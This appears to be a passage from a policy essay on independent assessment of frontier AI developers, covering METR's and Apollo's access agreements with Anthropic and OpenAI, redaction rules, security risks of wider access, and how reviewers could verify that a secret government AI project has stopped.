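Anthropic made no redactions to an earlier review, although it had more power over that one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) noted in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have blocked their review entirely. But they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later team had much more to reveal. Deeper access may therefore mean that assessors can publish less of what they learn.

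The chairman of the Commons committee, Liam Byrne, then asked for the full METR report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf because the missing material could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, 4 December, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Since he was willing to keep the material secret, the risk of publication was no longer a reason to refuse him, though the risk of a leak might still be.

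OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. METR's first assessment, for example, covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

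Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information or delay publication, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Being able to disclose a refusal would have mattered in the A-12 Avenger case, where the most useful early warnings were internal estimates that managers did not want to endorse.

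Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor with such ties. Gyges also points out that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. These are fair criticisms of METR as a regulator, but METR can still tell the public things that a company would rather play down, as it did about the early-warning threshold.

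In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge the assessors too and spot any who were too friendly to the company. She thinks the science is too young for anyone simply to certify that an AI is safe.

In a classified project, assessors might be unable to disclose that officials had removed something from their report. A useful rule would therefore bar anyone from redacting a report before it reaches the president, the board and the responsible committees. Officials could still decide what the public sees. The assessors would also need a fixed term and their own budget, so the project could not dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

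### The case for keeping the circle small

Each new reader is another person whom a foreign government can bribe, threaten or hack. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and searched its own systems for weaknesses in May. They also tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses. A team holding a government's AI secrets would attract more capable attackers.

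The Soviet Union would have needed years to build a satellite from a stolen design, but someone who steals model weights can use them almost at once. Wider access could also make the AI more dangerous if the leaked material helped rivals speed up. Anthropic gives this reason for its redactions, and it is reasonable even though it suits the company commercially. A spy or saboteur could also misuse a worker's power to halt training, so Hastings-Woodhouse requires senior approval for long pauses.

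These arguments apply most strongly to the weights and training methods. Reviewers can often do without those, since they mainly need test results, incident records, cost figures and conversations with staff. They could test a model on the project's computers without taking a copy away. Most of the rules would add dozens of people to a project that might employ hundreds. Officials who accept the risk of giving engineers and military users access would need a particular reason to refuse it to reviewers.

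### Proving that the work has stopped

Reviewers who want to confirm that a secret AI project has stopped would have to check its computers, its weights, its people and any project that might have taken over the work.

| Evidence | What reviewers would check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Electricity use, records of each job and the location of the chips | Training disguised as ordinary use, or done in rented data centers |
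| Weights | A log of every copy since training began | A copy made before the log or outside it |
| Staff | Where the main researchers went and what they now do | Research by AI systems, which appear on no payroll |
| Successor projects | Programs that received the old project's people, chips, money or methods | A program that the reviewers have no clearance to see |

Measuring electricity use helps, but it isn't precise enough on its own. Suppose a data center draws 1,000 megawatts and reviewers can account for 97 percent of it. The remaining 30 megawatts would be too little for another record-size training run but enough to run many copies of a finished model. Reviewers would also need the computers' own records, and someone outside the project would have to protect those records from editing.

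The project would have to limit and log copies of the weights from the first day of training so that reviewers could count them. It could also encrypt the weights and divide the key between two agencies, so that neither could run the model alone. Deleting every copy would be more convincing than locking the weights away, but officials would resist destroying something so expensive, and they might need the model later to study what went wrong.

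The reviewers' clearance would have to cover successor programs for a year or two after the project officially ended, to avoid the problem that DORIAN's transfer would have caused. The president or Congress would have to grant this access before the project began, while its managers had less to hide.

Foreign governments would also want proof, but they could not have this kind of access. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate project, probably at an Energy Department laboratory, to develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement. It would study how to detect hidden data centers from a distance and how to build controls into chips. Because the project would not need the AI's secrets, its staff could have lower clearances and work with other countries. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but there is no equally good way to measure what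 a chip has computed.
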